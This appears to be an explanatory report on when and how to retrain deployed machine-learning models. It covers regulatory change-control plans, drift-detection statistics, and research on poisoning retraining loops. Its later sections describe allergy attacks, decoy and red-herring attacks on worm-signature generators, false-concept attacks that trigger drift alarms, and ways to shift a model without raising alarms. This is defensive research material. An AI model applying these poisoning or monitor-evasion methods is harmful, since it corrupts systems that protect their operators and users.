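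An advertising company in the interviews put two people on each shift because newcomers panicked at the number of alerts. It also built a second model that learned which alerts staff had acted on and filtered out the rest. The filter reduces the workload, but staff then have to trust a model trained on choices their colleagues made when tired.

Approval can also become a formality, though even habitual review may catch a fault that automatic checks would miss. The closest evidence in the interviews concerns code rather than retrained models. Engineers said they reviewed one another's code mainly because good practice required it, and one manager thought reviewers "might catch some minor errors". Another manager remembered a large change in which someone had reversed the labels in the training data. A colleague noticed it while reading the code, and the manager could think of no other way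 they would have found it, since it would have lowered accuracy only slightly in production.

Investigators also need information that many teams do not keep. Only two of the seven focus groups held by Leest and colleagues described a map of which data feed into which others. Without one, investigators would have to ask around to find the processor that had switched to cents. Four groups were at what the researchers call an early stage of monitoring, with mostly manual processes and basic tracking that people seldom acted on.

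The number of models makes all of this harder. Ten of the engineers in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* mentioned a central queue of faults in live models, which was often too long for their teams to clear. At the pace of Google's pipelines, staff would have little time to trace the cause of every alarm.

Supporters of human review can answer part of this. A failing model does not have to stay in service during the investigation, because some teams switch to an older or simpler model until they have fixed the main one. In the cents example, the previous version would misread the amounts just as badly, but a simple model that ignored them would keep working.

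The objections about workload are strongest for organisations with hundreds of models. A team with three models and an alarm every few weeks could investigate each alarm properly, particularly if scheduled retraining already dealt with ordinary drift. The team would still be too slow to stop an attack that spread within minutes, as some computer worms have.

### Updates that a regulator approves in advance

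Regulators of medical devices have looked for a middle course. In the United States, a manufacturer needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell many kinds of device, and a significant change normally requires a new application. A law of December 2022 allows the agency to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes listed in the plan without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what a plan for a device that uses AI should contain:

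- a description of the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make, how often, and whether software or people will put them into effect;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing it, with the pass marks fixed beforehand;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

The FDA's current version of the guidance (2025), issued in August of that year, recommends the same three parts.

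In its 2024 text, the FDA asks manufacturers to name what will trigger retraining. It gives drift, a fixed period and a certain quantity of new data as examples, and does not choose between alarms and schedules. It will also consider plans in which software installs updates by itself, although it regards these as more complex and suggests that manufacturers limit how far an automatic update may go.

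The tests provide most of the control. Developers must not have access to the test data while they build the model, and the test data should generally come from different hospitals or clinics than the training data. The manufacturer compares each new version with the latest one and the original. Comparing it with the original is valuable in a retraining loop because a series of updates, each slightly worse than the one before, could add up to a serious decline. If a new version fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it records the result and does not release the update. It may repeat the test if an investigation finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

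The FDA also asks what would prevent someone from maliciously adding or deleting training data, and whether the manufacturer has criteria for returning devices to an earlier version.

One of the agency's hypothetical examples is software that monitors patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when their condition becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the software's sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original. An update that meets these conditions needs no new application. In a second scenario, the retrained model can predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this. The plan contained no tests for prediction, so the manufacturer has to apply again, even though the model has improved.

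The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers can choose not to have a plan. But the FDA says that departing from an existing plan would generally put the device in violation of federal law, and the government could seize the device or seek a court order.

Such a plan would not reveal that a data feed had switched units. But test data collected elsewhere, in the correct unit, would probably expose a model that had learned from the faulty feed. Such tests work less well for problems that nobody anticipated when writing them.

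The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for the systems it classes as high-risk, many of them outside medicine. These systems must go through a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements, and a "substantial modification" requires a new one. Under paragraph 4 of *Article 43*, a change to a system that continues to learn after release does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and included it in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, in the Act's introductory notes, describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A loop that retrains and releases models by itself seems to fit that description, but it is less clear that a model does if a person retrains and approves it once a month.

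Under Article 15(4) of the Act, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. The provision does not specify the measures or require a person to approve each new model.

Neither duty applies yet. In 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The list excludes software that detects financial fraud, so the bank's card classifier would probably be exempt from both duties.

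Makers of medical devices in the EU also face uncertainty about how the AI Act's assessment rules fit with existing device regulations when a product keeps learning, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*. Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, supports predetermined plans, according to its *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report*, but the country's device regulations do not yet formally provide for them.

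## Does an alarm mean that retraining will help?

A drift detector tests whether recent data differ from earlier data, but an operator deciding whether to retrain needs to know whether a new model would avoid enough mistakes to justify the cost of building and releasing it. Designs that retrain on every alarm assume that a change in the data makes retraining worthwhile. *A Multi-Criteria Automated MLOps Pipeline for Cost-Effective Cloud-Based Classifier Retraining* (2025), for example, proposes a pipeline that retrains a classifier when the data distribution changes significantly.

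### The data can change while the best rule stays the same

Suppose a bank loses €100 on every fraud it misses and pays €1 to check a payment, so checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of fraud is above 1%. Fraud occurs in one in 1,000 domestic payments and one in 50 foreign payments, so the best rule is to check all the foreign payments and none of the domestic ones. In summer the bank's customers travel, and the foreign share of its 10,000 daily payments rises from 10% to 30%.

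| Per day | Spring | Summer |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic payments (frauds among them) | 9,000 (9) | 7,000 (7) |
| Foreign payments (frauds among them) | 1,000 (20) | 3,000 (60) |
| Genuine payments checked | 980 | 2,940 |
| Frauds missed | 9 | 7 |
| Error rate | 9.9% | 29.5% |

An input monitor would raise an alarm because foreign payments have tripled, and an error monitor would raise one because the error rate has tripled too. But a model trained on the summer data would learn the same rule, so the bank would pay for retraining with no benefit. Some real drift is harmless in the same way. If the fraud rate among foreign payments fell from 2% to 1.5%, the bank should still check all of them.

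Sadeghian and colleagues allow retraining only when the current model's accuracy has fallen by a set amount, but they point out that this drop doesn't measure how much a new model would improve accuracy. It indicates the likely improvement only if a new model can regain the old accuracy. In the summer, the bank's model loses almost 20 points of accuracy, and retraining would recover none of them.

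### False alarms from repeated testing

Alarms also go off when nothing has changed, and they do so more often the more features are tested (the bank in the earlier example had 428). If 100 independent features are tested every day at the 1% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

The usual remedy is a stricter threshold. Testing each feature at the 0.01% level lowers the chance of a false alarm to about 1% a day, but the chance of at least one false alarm over a year is still 97%. This is because an ordinary significance test limits the risk of error for a single run, and the monitor runs every day for as long as the model is in service.

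Rare outcomes can make false alarms more common. Dasari tested ADWIN on the card data described earlier, in which 3.5% of transactions were fraudulent. In 51 of 54 trial configurations, false alarms used up all the allowed retrainings before drift was due to begin. According to Dasari, fraud was so rare that the error rate fluctuated too much for the test.

### Tests designed for continuous monitoring

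Sequential tests control the risk of false alarms over the whole life of a monitor. In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) build such a test around an imaginary gambler who bets that the data have changed.

For each new labelled case, the software computes a score, such as the correct value minus the model's prediction. It ranks this score among all the scores so far and turns the rank into a number *p* between 0 and 1. If the order of the cases carries no information, every value of *p* is equally likely. The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the values will be mostly high or mostly low. A bet on high values multiplies the capital by 1 + (*p* − 0.5), so a *p* of 0.9 turns 1 into 1.4 and a *p* of 0.1 turns it into 0.6.

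While nothing changes, the game is fair, and Ville's inequality limits the chance that the capital will ever reach *c* to 1/*c*. An operator who sets the alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever getting a false alarm, however long the monitor runs. The test can still react quickly, because 14 values of 0.9 in a row would take the capital from 1 to 111. Statisticians call the capital in such a game a conformal test martingale.

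Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines and then gave them red ones. The alarm typically came after 55 red wines with a neural network and after 156 with support vector regression. The fastest monitor needed only 29. It measured how far each wine's chemistry was from the nearest example in the training data and didn't use the quality ratings, so it couldn't show whether the predictions had become worse. Tests based on prediction errors can fail to raise an alarm when the inputs shift in a way the model handles well. Vovk and colleagues consider this correct, since such a shift doesn't require retraining.

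The gambler is slow to detect a change that follows a long quiet period, because bets on a change lose money while nothing changes. In simulations, the median capital after a million ordinary cases was about 10⁻¹⁷²⁰, and the gambler would have to win back these losses before a late change could raise the alarm. A method called CUSUM avoids this by comparing the current capital with its lowest earlier value, and the related Shiryaev–Roberts method adds up the gains from every possible starting point. Both methods replace the limit on the chance of ever having a false alarm with a guaranteed minimum average time until the first one.

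The number of cases before a false alarm can vary widely around its average. When Vovk and colleagues set the Shiryaev–Roberts method to average a million cases before a false alarm, the middle half of the false alarms came between 320,000 and 1.56 million cases. For teams that have to plan their retraining, they suggest scheduling a fixed date and retraining earlier only on strong evidence of change, with at most a 3% chance that a false alarm brings the date forward.

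Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that the original martingale's delay in detecting a change can grow in proportion to the length of the quiet period before it. Their version starts a new bet at every case and combines the results, and its delay grows only with the logarithm of that length. In one simulation it detected the latest changes about 350 times faster. They also limit early false alarms. If the method guarantees an average of a million cases before a false alarm, the chance of one within the first 10,000 is at most 1%.

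The theory assumes that cases are independent and follow a single distribution until a change occurs. Card payments differ between day and night and between weekdays and weekends, so a sensitive test could raise an alarm every Saturday. Vovk and colleagues recommend shuffling the cases within each batch before testing them. This hides such patterns if each batch covers a full cycle. None of these methods would have helped the bank in summer, because its payments really had changed and retraining would have been useless even though the alarm was correct.

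### Schedules against alarms in 3,933 runs

Dasari compared the value of different triggers directly. On artificial streams of 10,000 cases, the rule that linked inputs to labels changed at the halfway point. The change was abrupt, spread over 1,000 cases, or recurring, with the rule switching back and forth every 1,000 cases. Each policy had a budget of 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. In the main runs, a new model took effect 11, 105 or 520 cases after the trigger. Dasari tested three policies and a model that was never retrained:

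- a schedule that spread the budget evenly over the stream;
- an error threshold, which started retraining when the error rate over the last 200 predictions exceeded 27%;
- ADWIN, applied to the model's errors.

The table gives the average accuracy after the drift began for models that stayed frozen between retrainings.

| Policy | Abrupt | Gradual | Recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 0.703 | 0.712 | 0.560 |
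| Error threshold | 0.618 | 0.614 | 0.601 |
| ADWIN | 0.614 | 0.552 | 0.578 |
| Never retrained | 0.489 | 0.501 | 0.525 |

The schedule was clearly better under abrupt and gradual drift. Under recurring drift, both alarms did slightly better than the schedule because they tended to fire soon after each switch, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Dasari also used real network traffic and loan records. The schedule did better on both, beating ADWIN by 27 points under abrupt drift on the network data. However, each real dataset supplied only three separate streams.

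The error threshold failed because it reacted to noise. It used 66–77% of its budget before the drift, when retraining could achieve little. The setting probably explains much of this. The model's normal error rate was about 23.8%, so a window of 200 predictions would contain about 48 errors on average, and that number would commonly vary by 6 through chance. The threshold corresponds to 54 errors, which, by a rough calculation, a window from a stable stream would exceed about one time in eight. Dasari had chosen the setting in trial runs that aimed for at most one false alarm before the drift, and found that a threshold that rarely fired on one stream could fire repeatedly on another.

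ADWIN had the opposite problem and used only 30% of its budget under gradual drift, because a slow rise in errors rarely produces a sharp contrast between older and newer data.

The error-threshold policy worked better when the pipeline was slower. Under abrupt drift, its accuracy was 0.493 with the shortest of the three delays, hardly better than never retraining, and 0.717 with the longest, about as good as the schedule. With the shortest delay, the policy used its whole retraining budget before the drift. With the longest, it couldn't start a new retraining while another was in progress, so it averaged 3.7 retrainings before the drift and had enough budget left for 4.2 after it. A deliberate cooldown could have the same effect as the slow pipeline, so the comparison is weaker evidence against alarms than the averages suggest.

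Delay can also disrupt a retraining schedule. With a budget of 20 retrainings, one was scheduled every 500 cases, but each took 520 cases to enter service, so every second one was skipped.

Dasari then repeated the runs with a model that made a small adjustment after every labelled case. The choice of policy then made no practical difference, as none of 54 comparisons showed a gap that was both larger than 2 percentage points and large relative to the variation between runs. On the artificial data, all three policies scored between 0.771 and 0.772, and a model that was never fully retrained scored 0.774. The small adjustments had already adapted the model by the time a full retraining began. But such a model changes after every labelled case, with no release check between changes.

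The study is a single-author preprint that tested only linear classifiers, which are among the simplest models in use. Labels arrived immediately after each prediction. Dasari expects late labels to harm the alarms further. That seems likely for alarms based on errors, but a schedule would also have to train on older data. Dasari judged the policies mainly by accuracy, so a policy got no credit for using fewer retrainings. This favours a schedule designed to use the whole retraining budget over ADWIN, which often left most of it unused.

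### Retraining as a decision about future cost

If every retraining costs money, whether to retrain depends on how much it is likely to save. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) recommends retraining when the probability that the world has changed exceeds the cost of retraining divided by the cost of keeping an outdated model. If retraining costs €2,000 and keeping an outdated model would cost €10,000, the threshold is 20%. If retraining costs €9,000, the threshold rises to 90%. A conventional significance level doesn't depend on either cost.

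Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, go further and forecast how well future models will perform. They divide time into periods and look for the sequence of decisions that minimises

α × (number of retrainings) + (sum of the error rates in each period), where α = *c* / (*e* × *N*).

Here *c* is the cost of a retraining, *e* the cost of an error and *N* the number of predictions per period. Suppose a bank makes 10,000 predictions a week, an error costs €5 and a retraining costs €5,000. Then α is 0.1, and a retraining has to lower the error rate by one percentage point for ten weeks to break even.

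Regol and colleagues also prove that the best plan over *T* periods never includes more than *T* − √(α/*L*) retrainings, where *L* is the largest difference in error rate that training on the next period's data can make. If *T* is 8, *L* is 0.01 and α is 0.1, the limit is four retrainings. If α is 0.9 instead, the limit falls below one and the operator should keep the old model throughout. An operator with a reasonable estimate of *L* could use this limit to rule out retraining before setting up any monitor.

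Their method, called UPF, measures how accurate models trained in earlier periods were on later data and fits a simple regression to the results. From the date of training, the date of use, the gap between them and a summary of how far the data have shifted, the regression predicts the accuracy of the current model and of models that have not been trained yet, with a range of uncertainty. UPF then compares the future costs of retraining now and of waiting. It retrains only if the 95th percentile of the cost, which is close to a worst case, is lower with retraining.

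The researchers tested UPF on five real datasets and two artificial ones. Across a range of values of α, it had the lowest total cost on six of the seven. On the seventh, a set of flight delays, an earlier cost-aware method called CARA did slightly better. On Australian electricity prices, UPF averaged 2.5 retrainings when the retraining cost was low (α = 0.1) and 0.1 retrainings when it was high (α = 0.9). ADWIN averaged one retraining in both cases because it doesn't take cost into account. In the low-cost case, the best plan made with perfect knowledge of the future had 5.6 retrainings, so UPF still retrained too rarely.

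### Do the two studies conflict?

The results conflict on whether it is better to retrain on a schedule or when ADWIN raises an alarm. Dasari found that schedules did better under both abrupt and gradual drift. Regol and colleagues found that ADWIN at the 5% significance level had a lower total cost than a schedule on six of the seven datasets, even though they had tuned the schedule on earlier data. The margins were small, from 0.4% to about 6%.

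The studies used different models and set up the comparison differently. Dasari's study imposed no penalty for retraining within the budget, while Regol and colleagues penalized each retraining, which favors a detector that seldom fires. Dasari applied ADWIN to the model's errors, whereas Regol and colleagues applied it to the distribution of the labels.

Sadeghian and colleagues provide some evidence that it matters how heavily retraining is penalized. They tested scheduled retraining and an ADWIN trigger on 13 data streams with late labels. When one retraining was penalized as much as one wrong prediction, the schedule did better on seven streams and ADWIN on six. The table shows average ranks among the six policies they compared, where 1 is best.

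| Cost of one retraining, in wrong predictions | Schedule | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.92 | 2.69 |
| 200 | 4.00 | 3.15 |

The order reverses as retraining becomes more expensive, although the gap between the two is never statistically reliable. On a stream of poker hands with almost no drift, the schedule triggered 379 useless retrainings. So the results of Dasari and of Regol and colleagues are probably compatible, because schedules tend to win when retraining is cheap and alarms become more competitive as it gets more expensive. Both studies also count against retraining on every detection, because ADWIN did worse than a schedule in Dasari's study and worse than a method that forecasts costs in Regol and colleagues' study.

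What the monitor measures may matter as much as the cost of retraining. Katz (2026), in *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt*, kept a second "shadow" model that learned from every new case while the model in service stayed frozen. Retraining started when the two models differed by more than the frozen model's age would explain. In simulations, this policy had a lower total cost than a tuned schedule in all 72 settings with drift, by about a third on average. A CUSUM alarm on the difference between the two models' prediction scores did almost as well. Without drift, the schedule retrained about 47 times in 200 periods, compared with 1.4 times for the shadow policy.

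Both of Katz's triggers compare the old model with an up-to-date one, so they come much closer than an error rate to measuring the gain from retraining. The evidence is limited to artificial data and a simple statistical model, and Katz, who works for Airbnb, describes it as a proof of concept. A shadow model also needs continuous training, which for a large model could cost as much as the retraining it is supposed to save. It would then save only the costs of release.

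### An experiment with large models and late labels

None of these studies combined large models with labels that arrive weeks late. An experiment that did so would need a long record of real cases, including the date each label arrived. Researchers could divide two years of this data into months and train a version of the model at the end of each month, using only the labels available by then. They would then measure each version's accuracy in every later month. That takes 24 training runs and 276 measurements, after which they could replay any number of policies without further training.

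The policies should include a tuned schedule, alarms on inputs and alarms on errors, each with and without a minimum interval between retrainings, and a forecast of costs like that of Regol and colleagues. Each policy should have the same amount of earlier data for tuning. The researchers would test several costs per retraining and include a realistic delay before releasing each retrained model. They would also have to check a random sample of cases by hand, so that the results did not rest mainly on cases the model had flagged.

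For every alarm, the stored results would show whether the new version saved more than it cost. The researchers could then compare how often this happened after an alarm with how often it would have happened if they had retrained on random dates. If the two rates were about the same, the alarms would be no use for deciding when to retrain, however accurately they detected drift.

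## Can an outsider set off the alarm?

People outside an organisation produce much of the data that its monitors measure, such as customers' payments, senders' emails and developers' apps. An outsider who can add enough unusual data may be able to set off an alarm when nothing in the world has changed. If the alarm starts retraining, the new model may learn from the outsider's data. In the earlier worked example, a run of 46 errors set off the alarm, and the new model trained only on errors from that run.

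How hard it is for an outsider to set off the alarm depends on what the monitor measures. If it tracks inputs, submitting unusual ones may be enough. A monitor that tracks errors reacts only when labels contradict the model's predictions, so the outsider has to influence the labels or find inputs that the model misjudges. A bank's customers, for example, could influence the labels for a fraud model by disputing payments they really made.

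Some attackers only want to make the model worse. Korycki and Krawczyk describe two competitors that analyse the same data stream, one of which could gain by damaging the other's predictions. Other attackers want the model to make a particular mistake, such as approving one type of fraudulent payment. This is harder because the false data have to teach that mistake without ruining the rest of the model, or the release checks will probably catch the damage.

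An attacker can also waste the operator's money and labour without changing the model in service. If a retraining costs €5,000, one false alarm a week costs €260,000 a year, even if the release checks reject every new model. Labelling time can be wasted too. Korycki and Krawczyk point out that false data can look especially informative, so the system sends them to an expert, who may recognise them as false but only after spending time on them. Chen and colleagues' analysts, for example, labelled the 200 apps a month that the classifier was least certain about, so 50 apps built to confuse it could take up a quarter of their work.

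### Filters that blocked ordinary traffic

In the 2000s, researchers studied similar attacks on Hamsa and other programs that generated worm signatures automatically. One component of these programs collected suspicious network traffic, and another turned the patterns in it into a filter.

Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, showed how an outsider could turn such a system against the network it protected. The attacker sends traffic that the detector flags as suspicious but that contains the same patterns as ordinary traffic. The system then generates a signature for those patterns, and the filter blocks legitimate users. The attacker doesn't need a working worm because the filter itself does the damage, as the immune system does in an allergy.

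The attack exploited a difference between the two components. Many systems detected attacks by one method and wrote signatures by another, according to a blog summary of the research, *Paper 4* (2007). Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues describe one example, a generator called Autograph, in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*. Autograph looked for computers that probed many unused network addresses, then treated every valid connection from them as suspicious. It flagged a computer for its behaviour but wrote the signature from the content of its messages. The attacker controlled both, and could combine suspicious behaviour with whatever content they wanted the filter to block.

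An obvious defence is to check each signature against a sample of normal traffic before using it, but Chung and Mok argued in a later paper that some allergy attacks would get past this check.

### Decoys among the samples

Perdisci and colleagues instead wanted to show that a worm could prevent a generator from producing any useful signature. They targeted Polygraph, Hamsa's predecessor, whose designers had reported in 2005 that it could cope when 80% of its samples were not worms.

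In the attack, each copy of the worm travels with one or two decoys, which resemble the worm but are harmless because they lack the bytes that exploit the target's flaw. The detectors that Perdisci and colleagues considered would collect both. A honeypot, a computer set up as a trap, has no legitimate visitors, so it treats everything it receives as suspicious. A detector like Autograph's would treat the decoys as suspicious because they come from the same source as the worm.

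Polygraph could generate three types of signature. Two consist of byte strings that all the samples in a group share, either in any order or in a fixed order. Each decoy shares some random strings with the worm copy it accompanies. These strings are rarer in normal traffic than the bytes common to all copies of the worm, so Polygraph tends to group each copy with its own decoy. The resulting signature matches that pair but not the other copies.

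The third type gives each string a score and blocks traffic whose total exceeds a threshold. To defeat it, Perdisci and colleagues filled the decoys with strings that appear in 5% to 20% of normal web requests. Some innocent requests then scored higher than the worm. In one test, the highest threshold that still caught every copy of the worm also blocked 11.7% of normal requests. Any higher threshold let every copy through.

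An operator could use all three types together, so the attack fully succeeds only if none of them is useful. The researchers ran one set of 45 trials and another of 20, with different strings in the decoys. The table shows how often the attack worked.

| Signature type | First set, one decoy | First set, two decoys | Second set, one decoy | Second set, two decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared strings, any order | 73.3% | 88.9% | 65% | 95% |
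| Shared strings, fixed order | 60.0% | 73.3% | 40% | 90% |
| Scored strings | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| All three types | 44.4% | 62.2% | 20% | 85% |

With one decoy per worm, half of the samples are false, and all three types of signature failed together in fewer than half of the trials. That doesn't quite support the conclusion by Perdisci and colleagues that one decoy prevented Polygraph from producing useful signatures most of the time. Two decoys per worm made all three types fail in most trials, though only 67% of the samples were false, well below the 80% that Polygraph was supposed to tolerate. The 80% figure came from tests with ordinary traffic, and a learner that copes with random errors may still fail when an attacker chooses the errors.

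The trials were small, each using five copies of a simulated worm. Polygraph's software was not public, so the researchers wrote their own version from the published description.

### Correct labels can mislead too

Running the vulnerable program under observation would stop the decoys, because the defender can check whether a message takes control of it, which a harmless decoy never does. But Newsome, Karp and Song, who had designed Polygraph, showed in *Paragraph* that a worm can mislead the learner even if every label is correct.

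Their method was to add unnecessary strings, which they called red herrings, to real copies of the worm. Suppose there are α such strings and each copy includes each of them with probability *p*. After the learner has seen *s* copies, a given string has appeared in all of them with probability *p*ˢ. The learner therefore expects about α*p*ˢ unnecessary strings in every future copy, and its filter misses any copy that lacks even one. The expected share of worms that it misses is

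1 − *p*^(α*p*ˢ).

With 400 strings and a *p* of 0.995, the signature still contains about 242 unnecessary strings after the learner has seen 100 copies, and it misses 70% of new copies. More data eventually helps, but the worm keeps spreading while the learner collects it.

A second version exploits the updates directly. At first every copy of the worm contains all 400 strings, so the signature requires all 400. Once the filter is in use, the attacker leaves one string out of new copies, and the filter misses them until the learner receives one and updates the signature. The attacker then leaves out another string, and the updated signature fails on the next copies even though it fits all the evidence so far. The attacker controls when each update happens and what the learner can learn from it, which is very close to a poisoned trigger.

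Newsome and colleagues simulated a worm that could infect a million computers while a learner watched 1,000 network addresses. Without red herrings, the learner needed five copies of the worm to write a correct signature, and by then the worm had infected about 0.5% of the vulnerable computers. With random red herrings it infected 30.5%, and with the version that drops one string at a time it infected 33%. The simulation favored the defenders by assuming that every new signature reached the whole network instantly.

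Hamsa resisted the random version much better, missing 5% of new copies where Polygraph missed 70%, because it stops adding strings once a signature rarely matches normal traffic. But Newsome and colleagues also found that Hamsa's mathematical limit on missed worms covers only the copies already in the suspicious pool, not those the worm sends later.

They also described a way to make a filter misclassify a chosen type of message. Spammers could fill their emails with phrases from job offers. Users would correctly mark these emails as spam, and the filter might then start to block real job offers. A user who foresaw this might stop reporting the spam.

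### The gap between detection and learning

In these systems, the detector passed on suspicious samples without indicating which part of each sample mattered. The learner had to infer that from patterns the attacker had arranged. Perdisci and colleagues blamed weak detection, since designers had paid little attention to keeping false samples out, but the red herrings show that accurate detection is not enough. Newsome and colleagues recommended more research on software that watches a vulnerable program during an attack and records which bytes caused the harm, so that a learner could ignore the rest. Such software is harder to deploy because every monitoring point has to run the vulnerable program.

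Retraining loops have a similar gap. The Drift Detection Method checks only whether each prediction was wrong, but after an alarm the training program uses every recorded detail of those cases. The alarm shows that errors have become more common but not why, so the new model can learn a pattern that an outsider planted as easily as a real one.

The comparison is limited because the signature generators learned from a handful of samples, and the attacker supplied most or all of the suspicious ones. A bank that retrains on thousands of payments from many customers would be harder to mislead, especially if it kept older data in the training set. Newsome and colleagues also noted in 2006 that nobody had yet deployed automatic signature generation widely, so these attacks were on research software.

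Defenders can make the attacker's work harder. In *LISABETH*, Cavallaro, Lanzi and colleagues proposed using only a few samples from each network address, so that an attacker would have to coordinate many infected computers. They said their generator resisted poisoning better than Hamsa, but they tested it only on synthetic worms.

### False drift

Korycki and Krawczyk raise the same concern about drift detectors. They divide attacks into two types by whether the false cases form a pattern.

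In the first type, the attacker adds isolated false cases, such as genuine payments labelled as fraud for no consistent reason. In the second, the false cases resemble one another and have consistent labels, so together they look like a new rule that a classifier could learn. An attacker might produce hundreds of small payments to bakeries, all labelled as fraud. Korycki and Krawczyk call this a concept-based attack, because drift researchers usually call the relation between inputs and labels a "concept".

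According to Korycki and Krawczyk, only a coherent false concept causes a false alarm. Isolated false cases look like noise. They can slow a model's adaptation to real drift, but they don't indicate any particular change. A false concept looks like real drift, and software that removes outliers won't catch it because the false cases are consistent with one another. Building one takes considerable knowledge of the real data, so fewer attackers could do it.

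This distinction is too simple for detectors that only count errors. The Drift Detection Method doesn't check whether errors are related, so 46 consecutive false labels could set it off even if the payments had nothing in common. Scattered false labels could also set it off if they started suddenly. If an attacker reversed the labels of 10% of cases at random, a measured error rate of 5% would rise to 14%. The distinction works better when isolated false cases are rare, or when they are spread through the whole stream and cause no sudden rise in errors.

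To measure the damage, Korycki and Krawczyk used 12 data streams with 1 million to 9.6 million cases each. Six were artificial, and the others included sensor readings and records of network intrusions. For the isolated attacks, they changed the labels of 5% to 25% of the cases at random. For the coherent attacks, they inserted 10 to 100 false concepts of 250 cases each. Even the largest coherent attack involved only 25,000 false cases, or 2.5% of the shortest streams.

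They tested five existing detectors, not including ADWIN. Two of the five are refinements of the Drift Detection Method. Each detector decided when to update the same kind of decision tree. With 5% or 10% false labels, the trees lost accuracy but still worked acceptably. With a higher share of false labels, their accuracy was often close to that of random guessing.

The false concepts did more harm with far fewer cases. Korycki and Krawczyk report that accuracy with every existing detector eventually fell below random guessing. Random noise would not usually push a classifier below chance, so they take this as a sign that the trees had adapted to the attacker's data.

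### A detector designed to resist attack

Korycki and Krawczyk then built a detector that learns what the data normally look like instead of counting errors. It uses a Restricted Boltzmann Machine, a small neural network that stores a compressed description of its training data. The network reconstructs each new case and its label from this description, and the reconstructions get worse if the data have changed. The detector averages the reconstruction error over batches of 25 to 100 cases and tracks its trend. It then tests statistically whether the earlier trend helps predict the newer one, and raises an alarm if it doesn't.

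This basic version performed only slightly better than the existing detectors under attack, because the false cases also changed the network's model of normal data. The researchers added two protections. One limits how far extreme cases can move the network during training. The other adds a model of noise and switches off inputs that seem corrupted. Limiting extreme cases helped more against isolated false labels, the noise model helped more against false concepts, and the detector did best with both protections.

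The full version ranked first on all 12 streams under both types of attack. The next table compares it with WSTD, the best-ranked existing detector, using averages calculated from the published scores for each stream. In the tests with scarce labels, the detectors received labels for 5% to 30% of cases.

| Type of attack | Labels | WSTD | New detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated false cases | All | 0.66 | 0.82 |
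| False concepts | All | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Isolated false cases | Scarce | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| False concepts | Scarce | 0.34 | 0.66 |

The scores are hard to interpret. Korycki and Krawczyk define Relative Loss of Robustness as the share of performance that a system loses under attack, so a lower score should be better, yet they rank the highest scores as best. Their formula, which gives equal weight to five levels of attack, also couldn't produce a score above 0.2. The published figures may show the share of performance that survived, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The scores don't show how much accuracy each system lost, but they can be used to rank the systems, and the separate accuracy results are consistent with that ranking.

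The results with scarce labels matter for fraud detection, where most labels arrive late. Both detectors scored lower with fewer labels, but WSTD's score fell more. This makes sense, because a detector with only a few labelled cases can't average out the false ones as easily.

The experiment does not show how much of the damage came from false alarms, because Korycki and Krawczyk measured the accuracy of the whole system and did not count alarms. Some of the damage may have come from false cases that entered the training data without triggering an alarm. They also did not compare the system with a model retrained on a fixed schedule. Such a model would have learned from the false cases too, although each false concept might have made up a smaller share of its training data.

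Distinguishing an attack from a real change is a deeper problem for any detector. Korycki and Krawczyk assume that attacks make up a small part of the data and may come and go, while real drift becomes more and more common. This is often reasonable, but new types of fraud also start small. When the gift-card gang from the earlier example begins to test stolen cards, its payments form a small, coherent group with unexpected labels, much like a false concept. A detector that ignores such groups could miss the gang in its first days, when a response would save the most money. A patient attacker could also exploit the assumption by sending false data until it no longer looked temporary.

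The researchers also did not adapt their attacks to the new detector. They changed labels at random and produced the false concepts with standard software for artificial data. An attacker who knew about the noise model could try to design false cases that it would accept, just as Newsome and colleagues used their knowledge of Polygraph to attack it.

### Reports from systems in use

Outsiders have tried to mislead deployed learning systems. In 2018 Google described attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter. In 2015 Reuters reported allegations that an antivirus company had deliberately caused competitors' products to flag harmless files as malicious. The company denied it. If the allegations were true, those products would have harmed the customers they were supposed to protect, much as in an allergy attack.

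Both reports show that some people have a motive to corrupt what a filter learns, and the Gmail case shows that some have tried. Neither report was about an alarm that started a retraining. The evidence that outsiders could corrupt a filter by setting off a drift alarm comes from experiments.

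## Can an outsider shift the model without an alarm?

An attacker who wants to change what a model learns often has good reason to avoid an alarm, since it may lead an engineer to inspect the data. Many loops also retrain on a schedule, so false data will reach the next model if nobody notices them. Some changes escape a drift detector because of how it compares data. Others would be obvious if made all at once, but an attacker can spread them over many rounds of retraining.

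### Changes that cancel out

A typical drift detector compares the average contents of two windows, so it raises no alarm when the averages match, however much the data vary within each window. Hinder and colleagues worked out which changes this method can't detect.

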